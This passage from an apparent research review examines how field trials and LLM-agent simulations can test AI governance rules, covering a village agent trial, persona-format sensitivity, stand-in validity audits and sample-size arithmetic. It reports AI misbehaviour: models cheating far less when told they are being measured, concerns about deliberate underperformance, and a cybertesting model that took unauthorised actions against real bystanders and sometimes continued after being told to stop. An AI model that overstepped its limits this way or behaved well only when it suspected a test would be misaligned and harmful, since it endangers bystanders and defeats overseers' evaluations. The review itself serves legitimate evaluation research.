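A regulator would want to know whether the second agent helped, since a supervisor is a governance measure. The trial doesn't show this because Anthropic changed the models and the tools at the same time. The Journal's result is more useful because it shows that field results, like simulation results, may not carry over to a new setting. Anyone who had approved the system after watching it in Anthropic's offices would have been wrong about how it would perform in the next office. A trial has to include the kind of people who will later try to exploit the agent.

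### 239 agents in a Californian village

A much larger trial took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Healdsburg, California. In a plan published beforehand (Edge Esmeralda, 2026), the organisers expected more than 500 people in total, with about 150 there at a time. They argued that agents in synthetic worlds have no ties to particular people, whereas the village's residents would share meals and have to live with whatever their agents did. Among other questions, they asked whether agents would collude in ways their owners never intended.

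Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports the results of a trial with 239 agents. The organisers supplied most of them, but residents with technical skills could connect their own. The agents recommended events, booked places and negotiated introductions with other residents' agents. Residents sent them 4,866 recorded messages, an average of about 20 per agent, or less than one a day.

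The matching system found 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them to residents. In 147 cases, both people agreed and began chatting. In those cases, the agents negotiated for a median of 4.9 seconds, but both people's approval came a median of 20 hours after the system found the match. A simulation that replaces the residents with language models could easily miss that delay and make any strategy that requires human approval look much faster than it is.

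Agents also helped to spend real money. Residents created 82 AI personas, each with its own written values, to judge 35 proposals for a community fund. A program combined the personas' judgements into ten allocations of $1,000, for things including a sauna, filament for 3D printers and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. The residents did not confirm the final allocation before it went into the public ledger. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, and another corrected a vote. The organisers could have properly measured how closely the personas matched their owners by asking all 82 owners to divide the money themselves before seeing their personas' judgements.

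One resident built the agents a forum, where they wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution". They were still revising it, so the village provides evidence about how agents discuss rules but hardly any about whether they obey them. 虎嗅网's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) describes two disputes on the forum. In one, two agents that seemed to be answering each other turned out to be a single account using two names. Any rule that counted agents' voices would have counted that account twice. In the other, an agent proposed packaging and selling the forum's discussions, and other agents objected.

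The agents also used up the village's shared supply of AI credits, although each was only trying to help its own resident. This is the fishery problem, arising in a real community without anyone designing it. However, the village had no comparison group. The plan predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people whose agents lay dormant, but sociable people may use their agents more. For the next village, Cosmos Institute wants to compare activities led by people, by agents with human approval, and by a mixture of the two.

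### Agents that suspect a test

Trials in real settings are needed partly because agents may behave differently in a simulation than they do at work. The main reason to expect a difference is test awareness. An agent that recognises a test might behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report also raises the possibility that an agent might deliberately underperform.

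Recent models very often consider whether they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model did so in 96 per cent of rounds, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings, which linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

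In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models tend to cheat and added one line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an openly announced test of Fable 5.2 would reveal only about a fifth of the cheating that an unannounced one would.

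### Telling a model that its target was real

An incident at AISI in July 2026, however, shows a risk of trials in real settings. AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier model, Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it targeted people unconnected to the test and described them as part of the exercise.

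In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model acted as it did because it sincerely believed its targets were simulated. They replayed the incident in a simulation up to just before the misconduct, edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the target was a real, unrelated person, and let the model continue. Even 16 such edits did not lower the rate of misconduct. When the researchers asked the model directly, it often said that going ahead would harm a real person. An explicit instruction to stop greatly reduced the misconduct, but the model still went ahead in three of 25 attempts.

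Misconduct in a simulation is therefore hard to dismiss as play-acting, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. But the replay was also a simulation, so the model may have doubted the new evidence it was given too. The replay also began after a run had already gone wrong, so it can show how likely the next step was from that point, but not how often agents reach it.

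Newer Claude models did better in a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios. They also raised the possibility of a conduct test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models have improved or just become better at detecting the test.

The two AISI findings are compatible. They concern different models, and a model can wonder constantly about tests without changing what it does. Together they suggest giving more weight to bad behaviour in a simulation than to good behaviour. If agents cheat under a proposed rule in a simulation, the company has good reason to worry. If they all comply while suspecting a test, it has learned rather little. (Language models that stand in for people can also guess what a study is about, which is a separate problem.)

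A simulation can still identify the better of two strategies when agents suspect they are being tested. If that suspicion halves violations under both yearly inspection and continuous monitoring, the better strategy still has fewer violations. The comparison can be misleading if suspicion affects one strategy more than the other. For example, instructions that mention constant monitoring may make an agent suspect a test when instructions that mention a yearly visit do not. The simulation could then exaggerate the benefit of monitoring.

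Trials in real settings do not completely remove the problem, because some models' outputs describe real work as a simulation.

### What a field trial cannot do

No responsible regulator would let agents cause a disaster to see how well the rules contain it, and a trial without a disaster proves less than it seems to. If $n$ independent agents complete a trial without serious harm, the highest rate of harm that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

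$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if none of the 239 agents in the village had caused serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1.3 per cent per agent every four weeks. At that rate, a company with 10,000 such agents might see about 125 serious cases every four weeks. This calculation understates the possible rate because it treats the agents as independent, and agents that share a model and talk to one another are not.

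Small disasters are also unfair to bystanders, such as the people Mythos 5 targeted in July, who had not agreed to take part. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, which is safer but makes the tests less like real use.

It is also hard to find a fair comparison. A company can put half of its agents under a new rule, but agents copy one another, so the rule may also change the behaviour of the other half. Comparing separate branches would be cleaner, particularly if the company chose at random which branches got the rule first. A national law is harder to test because no two countries are identical except for the law.

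A trial also takes as long as the period it studies, and the AI models change in the meantime, as they did between the shop's two phases. Anyone who wants to look further ahead than the trial has to extrapolate, using some kind of predictive model.

### The same agents in both settings

Running the same agents under the same rules in a simulation and in the field could settle the dispute over simulations, at least for particular kinds of agent and rule. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a governance strategy.

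Let $v_F(A)$ be the share of agents that break a rule in the field under strategy $A$, and $v_S(A)$ the share in the simulation. The gap that matters for choosing between strategies $A$ and $B$ is

$$\delta = [v_F(A) - v_F(B)] - [v_S(A) - v_S(B)]$$

Suppose violation rates are 4 per cent under yearly inspection and 2 per cent under continuous monitoring in the simulation, but 8 and 6 per cent in the field. Then $\delta$ is zero, because continuous monitoring lowers the rate by 2 points in both. The simulation greatly underestimated misconduct, but its results would still have led to the better strategy. If the field rates were instead 3 per cent under yearly inspection and 5 per cent under continuous monitoring, $\delta$ would be −4 points and the simulation's results would have led to the worse strategy.

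The researchers should publish the simulation's predictions before the field trial starts, so that nobody can adjust the model afterwards. They should also run two versions of the simulation, one that is obviously a test and one built from the company's real tools and records. If the obvious version's results are much further from the field results than the realistic one's, the agents' awareness of being tested is a likely cause. A cheaper first step would be to adapt AISI's replay method by taking ordinary moments from the records of working agents and checking whether the simulated agents do what the real ones did next.

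The field trial would need about 1,140 independent agents under each strategy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in violations from 4 to 2 per cent. Splitting the village's 239 agents in half would produce about five offenders in one group and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company with 10,000 purchasing agents has enough for the trial, and it could repeat the comparison whenever it replaced the model behind them.

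## Whether language models behave like the people they stand for

When a language model plays a human inspector, supplier or finance minister, researchers have to compare its behavior with that of people, not with that of working AI agents.

Supporters of such stand-ins think language models have learned from so much writing about human conduct that they can replace the decision rules modellers write by hand. A language model might find a loophole that nobody had listed as an option, which the firms in He's model cannot do. Jacy Anthis, an advocate of the method, also argues in Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* that society is changing fast enough to need research tools that can keep pace.

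Critics suspect that the models only appear to behave like people. A model may reproduce the published result of a famous experiment because that result was in its training data (researchers call this contamination) or because the prompt hints at it. In both cases the simulation would match the experiment and still be useless for predicting how people will respond to a new rule.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

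Joon Sung Park, who led the work on Smallville, has since tried to simulate real individuals. For Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these two weeks later. The researchers simulated each participant by giving a language model the interview transcript and telling it to imitate that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

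Accuracy here means how often the simulation picks the same answer as the real person on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The interview-based agents scored 69.4 per cent, and adding survey answers raised this to 72.8 per cent. People do not always agree with themselves, so Park and colleagues use the participants' own consistency after two weeks, 79.5 per cent, as the benchmark. Dividing the first figure by the benchmark gives

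$$\frac{69.4}{79.5} \approx 87\%$$

An earlier version of the study produced the better-known figure of 85 per cent. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation of how adults with different skills judge Canada's national AI strategy, cites that figure as evidence for the method.

These ratios are flattering. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3 per cent, or 75 per cent of the benchmark, without any knowledge of the individual. A stricter measure is how much of the distance between that guess and the benchmark the agents cover:

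$$\frac{69.4 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} = 50\%$$

With the survey answers, the score is 67 per cent, which is still impressive. But agents given only facts such as a person's age, race and politics scored 60.4 per cent, barely better than guessing the most common answer. A governance simulation that describes its inspector only as a 45-year-old civil servant from Ohio therefore probably produces a generic inspector.

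The interviews did not improve predictions when money was at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based agents' choices in the economic games differed from people's by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The agents' choices were also closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most. This is worrying for governance, because a firm deciding whether to break a rule for profit faces a choice more like those in the games than those in the survey.

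The agents did better at predicting which experiments would have large effects. Simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments, but the simulated effects were typically about five times too large, even for agents with both interviews and surveys.

A larger study suggests that this ability is not just memory. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including those from studies still unpublished when its training data ended, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They were less accurate for 15 much larger studies. The model usually got the direction right but overestimated the effects about twofold, according to taz's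 *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*. A regulator could use such a model to decide which of several warning letters to try first, but not to estimate how many inspectors the best letter would save.

### An audit of 576 simulated societies

Survey respondents answer alone, but simulated firms and citizens must react to one another. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 such simulations from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. The auditors judged each simulation against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

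| Principle | What it requires | Studies that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ, for example in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what others do, not to a summary the researcher wrote | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
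| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out what the study is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

At least 91.1 per cent of the studies broke one or more of the six principles, and only 14 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six. The rest did not report enough to be judged fully. Each percentage in the table excludes studies with missing information on that principle, so the auditors regard the percentages as upper limits. Among the 13 studies of norms, compliance and sanctions, the group closest to governance, only about one in twelve met the Realism principle.

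To test Unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to work out its purpose. The models succeeded in 65.2 per cent of cases. Experiments on public goods and shared resources, such as fisheries, were especially easy to recognise, and only 10.5 per cent of those passed the test. The test measures what a model can infer when asked, but a stand-in may guess a study's purpose without changing its behaviour, as may an AI agent that suspects it is being tested.

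The same six models judged whether the prompts steered agents towards the expected result, and flagged 50.6 per cent of them. That figure is a rough estimate. GPT-5.6 Terra cleared 28 per cent of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash 73 per cent. The models also agreed only moderately with people who checked a sample of the prompts, partly because the models tended to treat harmless descriptions of personality as steering.

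The auditors then reran five experiments with the faults removed. One tested social balance, the theory that friendships among three people settle into stable patterns, such as two friends who share an enemy. The original prompt told each of three agents exactly who liked whom. All the recent models the auditors tested recognised the theory from this prompt, and some agents in the rerun named it in their reasoning. In the new design, the agents had personalities and had to infer one another's relationships from conversation. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. An agent whose two friends were enemies typically remarked on the awkwardness and kept both friends.

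Conversation alone made almost no difference. The share fell by 14 percentage points when the auditors added personalities and by 26 when they hid the theory. If they added these changes one after another, as the totals suggest, the 26 points include the 14, and the personalities caused about half of the fall. The new design also measured relationships differently, by scoring the tone of the agents' descriptions. The auditors did not compare either result with data on real people, so the experiment shows that the effect depended on the design but not which design comes closer to human behavior.

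The other replications had mixed results. One original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the habit of believing what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing a false news story fell from 56 to 33 per cent. But a well-known pattern in social networks, in which a few members have most of the friendships, still appeared after the redesign. All the balance and news runs used models that are now old, such as Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

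An earlier pilot by the same team covered 39 papers and used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4, which recognised the purpose in 50.8 per cent of cases. The auditors conclude from the rise to 65.2 per cent that the problem gets worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the set of studies changed as well as the models, and the newer models may have been trained on some of the 576 studies. Giving old and new models the same prompts would be a fairer test. For now, the comparison mainly shows that the problem persists in better models.

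### Five tests with known human results

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compares groups of agents directly with published human data. The benchmark, called SILICA, has five parts:

- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** Two players choose ten times between cooperating and betraying each other.
- **Public goods.** Four players decide how much of their 20 points to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool pays 0.4 points to every player, so the group gains 1.6 while the contributor loses 0.6. In one version, players can pay to punish others.
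- **Bargaining.** Players divide money or entrust it to each other.
- **The 11–20 game.** Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, with a bonus for asking exactly one less than the opponent.
- **Naming.** Random pairs among 24 players try to pick the same name, until the whole group shares one.

Bin Tareaf tested 12 openly available models in more than 9,000 runs. Most of the models were small enough to be several generations behind the best. The table compares some of the results with those from humans.

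| Measure | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | Contribute about 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, tenth round | Contribute about 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Offer when dividing 100 points | About 40 | 1 of 12 |
| Group agrees on a name | Always | 10 of 12, in most runs |

The models tended to behave like people at first and differently later. People contribute less to the pool over successive rounds, but seven of the 11 models contributed more. The most troubling difference for governance is the effect of punishment, which raises contributions among people but lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The more a model's agents spent on punishment, the further their contributions usually fell. A simulation that used these models to stand in for human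 suppliers would suggest, probably wrongly, that sanctions backfire.

The contamination check changes the ultimatum game so that the textbook answer earns fewer points. In the standard game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf instead gave the responder 40 points for refusing, and presented every model with the same offers, from 10 to 50. A player who responds to the payoffs should now refuse an offer of 37, while one who repeats the human result should accept it.

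R1-Distill was the only model to set the correct limit for refusing offers, and the only one trained in step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were reproducing the human limit. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. An average refusal rate would have hidden these differences.

The most instructive mistake was in interpreting the naming game. Other researchers had already argued over whether language models negotiate a shared name or just repeat an experiment they have read about. With six models, the groups agreed by the 50th interaction, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement. Records survived for five of those models, and they show that each of the first 20 pairs had matched on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the agents were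 retrieving a known result instead of negotiating.

But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program counted any unreadable reply as the first name. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models still converged on a single name, but they now needed 75 to 129 interactions. They shared a preference for a particular name, and they negotiated once they no longer saw the names in the same order. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took at least 14 times as long as before and failed to converge in one of three runs. The quick agreement was real, but the first explanation for it was wrong, and Bin Tareaf discovered this only because looking through the transcripts had led to the test with shuffled lists.

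None of this shows how the best current models would do. They would probably pass the altered ultimatum game, since they reason well, but reasoning well does not make a model behave more like people. R1-Distill was no closer than the others to human levels of cooperation, and Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 was too rational in their money games. The human results are also limited, because they come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel.

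### Governance questions that depend on the resemblance

Language models can answer some questions only if they behave like the people they stand for, such as how many members of the public will obey a rule, how many firms will evade it, whether inspectors will relax after a quiet year, and whether an employee will report an incident. Similarly, a government could rely on the simulated opinions in *Conditional Endorsement* only if real adults with the same skills would hold similar opinions.

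Language models do not need to behave like people in studies of the AI agents themselves, and the PIMMUR principles explicitly exempt studies of what groups of machines do. A simulated inspector does not need to be realistic either if the only question is whether inspections can keep up with a growing fleet.

Evasion falls partly into both groups. If a model playing a firm finds a legal way around a rule, a lawyer can check that the loophole exists, whether or not any executive would have thought of it. Models can therefore help find weaknesses in a draft law even if they imitate managers poorly. Estimating how many firms would use the loophole is much harder, because that depends on what real managers notice, fear and think they can get away with.

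### Predicting people after the training data ends

The dispute would be easier to settle with human data collected after the model was trained, because the model cannot have memorised them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares pretended and genuine ignorance in forecasting and concludes that telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a good substitute.

Pew Research Center tested whether a language model would express the same opinions as the people it stood for. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a digital twin of each of several thousand members of its American survey panel. According to its *Methodology* (2026), each twin had a detailed profile, including past votes and 71 answers from a 2025 survey. The twins then took three surveys that their human counterparts had taken in early 2026, after the model's training data ended.

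Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that results from people and their simulated twins differed by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. Some of the worst errors concerned AI infrastructure. A quarter of adults had heard a lot about data centres, but only 3 per cent of the twins had. The twins also missed a fall in President Trump's approval. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that his approval fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April, while the simulated figure stayed at 46 per cent. Repeating Pew's figure of 40 per cent from autumn 2025 would have been more accurate both times.

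The twins' answers were also too uniform. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98 per cent of the twins answered that China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 per cent of real adults. This uniformity is a serious problem in a governance simulation, where a small minority may cause most of the harm. If 3 per cent of real firms would cheat, a simulated population that leaves out rare answers might contain no cheats.

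Predicting the effect of a change seems to be easier than predicting what people think. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. One way to score such forecasts is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the forecasts}}{\text{mean squared error of a simple guess}}$$

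where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the guess. For GPT-6 Astra, the errors were 0.0213 for its forecasts and 0.0348 for guessing the average effect in the other papers, so its skill was about 0.39. This is encouraging for comparisons of governance strategies, but Vivalt's models forecast the results directly, without playing the participants.

A test for governance could use a real change in enforcement. Suppose a regulator plans to warn half of 2,000 firms, chosen at random, that it will audit their AI agents. Before the warnings go out, researchers would publish three predictions of how much violations will fall: one from a simulation with stand-ins, one from the same language model asked directly, and one from a simple hand-written rule. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests also fixing the prompts, the scoring and the rule for choosing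 a model before that model is released, so that nobody can keep adjusting the prompts until the stand-ins give a convenient answer.

Direct forecasting is an important alternative to simulation. In GPS-Bench, one model considering all the actors together predicted the effects of policies better than separate agents did. If the same were true here, the regulator could skip simulating 2,000 firms whenever it only needed the size of the effect. The simulation would be justified only if it correctly predicted something more detailed, such as which firms evade the audits and how.

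## Whether results survive small changes to the simulation

Even if a simulation correctly predicted which of the 2,000 firms would evade the audits, the regulator should check whether the prediction would have changed if the programmer had described each firm in a table instead of a paragraph. If it would have, the correct prediction may have been luck, and the next one could easily be wrong.

Every approach that relies on simulation has to consider whether its results survive small changes. People who model societies have to decide who moves first and who can see whom. Those who explore many possible futures vary growth rates and costs thousands of times, but usually within one program. Researchers who study AI agents for their own sake still need to know whether a finding reflects the agents or the test setup.

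In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models, mostly small or old ones, vague instructions such as "Do what you want." Each model worked both in folders of realistic public-service records, for example from a hospital planning its ward shifts, and in a nearly empty folder. With records to read, the agents probed the limits of their environment 60 per cent less often. The models ranked similarly in both settings by how often they produced something (a correlation of 0.79), but their rankings by whether they read the files before acting were barely related (0.19). A company that used the nearly empty folder to choose the model most likely to read files first could therefore have chosen badly.

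### One persona in three formats

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California tested a much smaller change, which was how the prompt formatted each agent's description. They had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompt described each agent as a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. This description was two sentences of prose in one version, a bulleted list in another and a small table in a third. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

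GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose persona and 23.0 per cent of the time with the list, a fall of 75.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3).

The wording also changed slightly between the prose and the list, so the format might not explain the whole fall. But the list and the table used almost identical phrases, and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated about 97 per cent of the time with the table. For this model, the layout alone made a difference of 74 points between the list and the table.

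Ye and colleagues also measured whether interaction makes such effects larger. If $Y$ is the cooperation rate, the sensitivity to a change from format $c_0$ to format $c_1$ is

$$S = \left|E[Y \mid c_1] - E[Y \mid c_0]\right|$$

They calculated $S$ for two copies of a model playing each other, and again for one copy playing four simple programs. One program always cooperates, one always betrays, one chooses at random and one copies the agent's previous move. Averaging over the four programs gives $S_{\text{fixed}}$, and the effect of interaction is

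$$A = S_{\text{two copies}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

A positive $A$ means that interaction enlarged the effect. The table gives both sensitivities in percentage points.

| Model | Prose to list: programs | Prose to list: two copies | Prose to table: programs | Prose to table: two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
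| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction enlarged the effect of changing prose to a list in three model families and shrank it in DeepSeek. Retaliation may explain the increase, since one early betrayal can set off betrayals in all the later rounds. But interaction shrank the effect of changing prose to a table in GPT-5.2 and Claude, so it does not simply magnify small differences.

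An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2 points a round more against the program that always cooperates than agents with the prose did. That is the largest gap possible, so the agents with the table must have betrayed the program in practically every round and the agents with the prose in practically none. Yet two agents with the table hardly ever betrayed each other. Someone who tested the agents only against the program would therefore have thought that the table made them ruthless, even though it had almost no effect when they played each other.

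These experiments measure how much agents cooperate, whereas a governance study compares two rules. As with test awareness, the comparison is misleading only if changing the format affects one rule more than the other. Ye and colleagues did not test this, but their figures suggest that a penalty for betrayal could raise cooperation by at most 1.8 points among GPT-5.2 agents with prose personas, and by up to 77 points among those with list personas. The persona format could therefore determine whether the penalty appears useless or essential.

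In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions discussed AI regulation on a social network. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the personas from lists into prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action, such as a reply or a new post, 99.7 per cent of the time, but often addressed it to a different agent. The share of interactions within the same opinion group fell by 5.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and rose by 7.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Comparing only the kinds of action would have missed this change.

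### The TRAILS audit

Ye and colleagues propose looking for such effects systematically with a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It covers the simulation's design at three levels and how the program presents that design to the model. The right-hand column applies the checklist to the fleet of purchasing agents.

| Level | What researchers can vary | Example |
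|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model, persona, goals, memory | Let each agent remember 50 invoices instead of ten |
| Interaction | Turn order, who sees whom, timing of interventions | Hide other agents' penalties |
| System | Network, institutions, population size | Split the fleet between two departments |
| Presentation, at any level | Format, order of instructions, labels | Put the spending rule in a table |

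Researchers then fill in an audit card in five steps. They state the claim, for example that continuous monitoring loses less money than yearly inspection. They list the changes they will try and judge which ones correspond to something real. Before running any tests, they write down which results would still support the claim. Afterward, they report the effects and give one of four verdicts. The claim is robust if it survives every change tested, scope-limited if it holds only under some realistic conditions, implementation-sensitive if irrelevant details overturn it, and inconclusive if the tests were too few or too imprecise.

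Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own simulations. The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably was implementation-sensitive. The claim that the social network produced echo chambers was inconclusive, because they had not set a threshold for what counts as one.

Small laboratories may object that they lack the resources to test everything, so the earlier paper recommends matching the amount of testing to the claim. A study that only looks for ideas needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most. This is sensible, but it means that most governance simulations need the most extensive checks.

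Audits can also produce conflicting results. In the earlier paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened clustering by opinion, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the later paper, the number of posts had little effect, while activity had a clear one. Both papers used 30 runs per setting, so one audit of this size is not enough to show that a design choice is harmless.

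### How many runs are enough

The $3/n$ rule for clean field trials also works for simulations. To show, at 95 per cent confidence, that disasters happen in at most 1 per cent of runs, a researcher needs about 300 runs without one. The rule is an approximation for large $n$, and the exact limit is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Five clean runs are therefore still compatible with a disaster rate of 45 per cent.

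Comparing two strategies takes more. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between disaster rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs per strategy is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing disaster rates of 10 and 5 per cent takes about 430 runs per strategy. With only 30 runs each, the researcher would expect three disasters under one strategy and one or two under the other, which is too small a difference to rule out chance.

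Comparing averages of a continuous measure, such as money lost, usually takes fewer runs. But with five runs per condition, as in several of the fishery experiments, a researcher has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about twice the standard deviation between runs.

Adding agents to a run is a poor substitute for adding runs. If a run has $m$ agents and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

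$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, also conclude that each group of interacting agents should count as one observation. They gave eight copies of a model private briefings about a budget and let them talk for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then changed more than the answers of copies that got the same briefings but did not talk. About three-quarters of this extra change also appeared in copies that wrote only to themselves, so conversation may not be the main cause. But the advice is still sound. All the agents in a run experience the same thefts, laws and shortages, so their outcomes are not independent.

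### What the runs cost

With language models, the cost of hundreds of runs depends mainly on the length of each run and the number of agents.

*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of agents with different values, used 1.32 billion tokens for 312 runs, which averaged 46 steps with 16 agents alive. *E2SIM* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, each of the 312 runs would cost about $1. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test how agents adapt, reports about $50 or $150 per run, depending on the model. The last row of the table applies Luna's prices to the tokens used in the second Emergence World experiment, assuming the same mix of input and output as in *Human Values Matter*.

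| Kind of run | Cost of one run | Cost of 860 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Community of 16 agents, 46 steps | $1 | $900 |
| *FutureSim* with DeepSeek V4 Pro | $50 | $43,000 |
| *FutureSim* with Qwen3.6 Plus | $150 | $129,000 |
| Town of ten agents, 16 days | $1,500 | $1.3 million |

A government could pay for any of these, but most university groups could afford only the first. The towns also run in real time. Running 860 of them one after another would take 38 years, so researchers would have to run many at once.

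When disasters are rare, branching can save money because the researcher doesn't have to simulate the quiet early days again for each branch. Suppose the town's bank fails in 60 of 300 runs, and a tenth of the new branches started from those failures end in collapse. The estimated rate of collapse by this route is 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent. This excludes collapses that happen without a bank failure.

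Researchers can also check robustness without a separate set of runs for each design choice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that randomising many incidental choices together and averaging the results came close to controlling for each one separately, with about 51 times less computing. A governance study comparing two strategies could randomly choose a persona format, turn order and model for each pair of runs, and use them for both strategies. Researchers should still report the results for each model separately, because an average can hide the fact that a rule helps one model and harms another.

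### Repeating and rebuilding a study

The simplest check is to repeat the run with new random seeds. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the same world of 50 agents, who had no task and could talk to anyone on three social platforms. Of 37 measures, 32 were stable across the ten runs. Alisch and colleagues complain that most published findings in this field come from a single run. The figures for each town in Emergence World also come from a single run.

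Some pairs of agents became regular partners in several worlds, more than chance would explain. Five worlds would have been too few to detect this. The pattern did not appear with the other models and sets of personas that Alisch and colleagues tried. Repeating a run shows how much of a result is due to chance, but measuring the model's effect requires changing the model.

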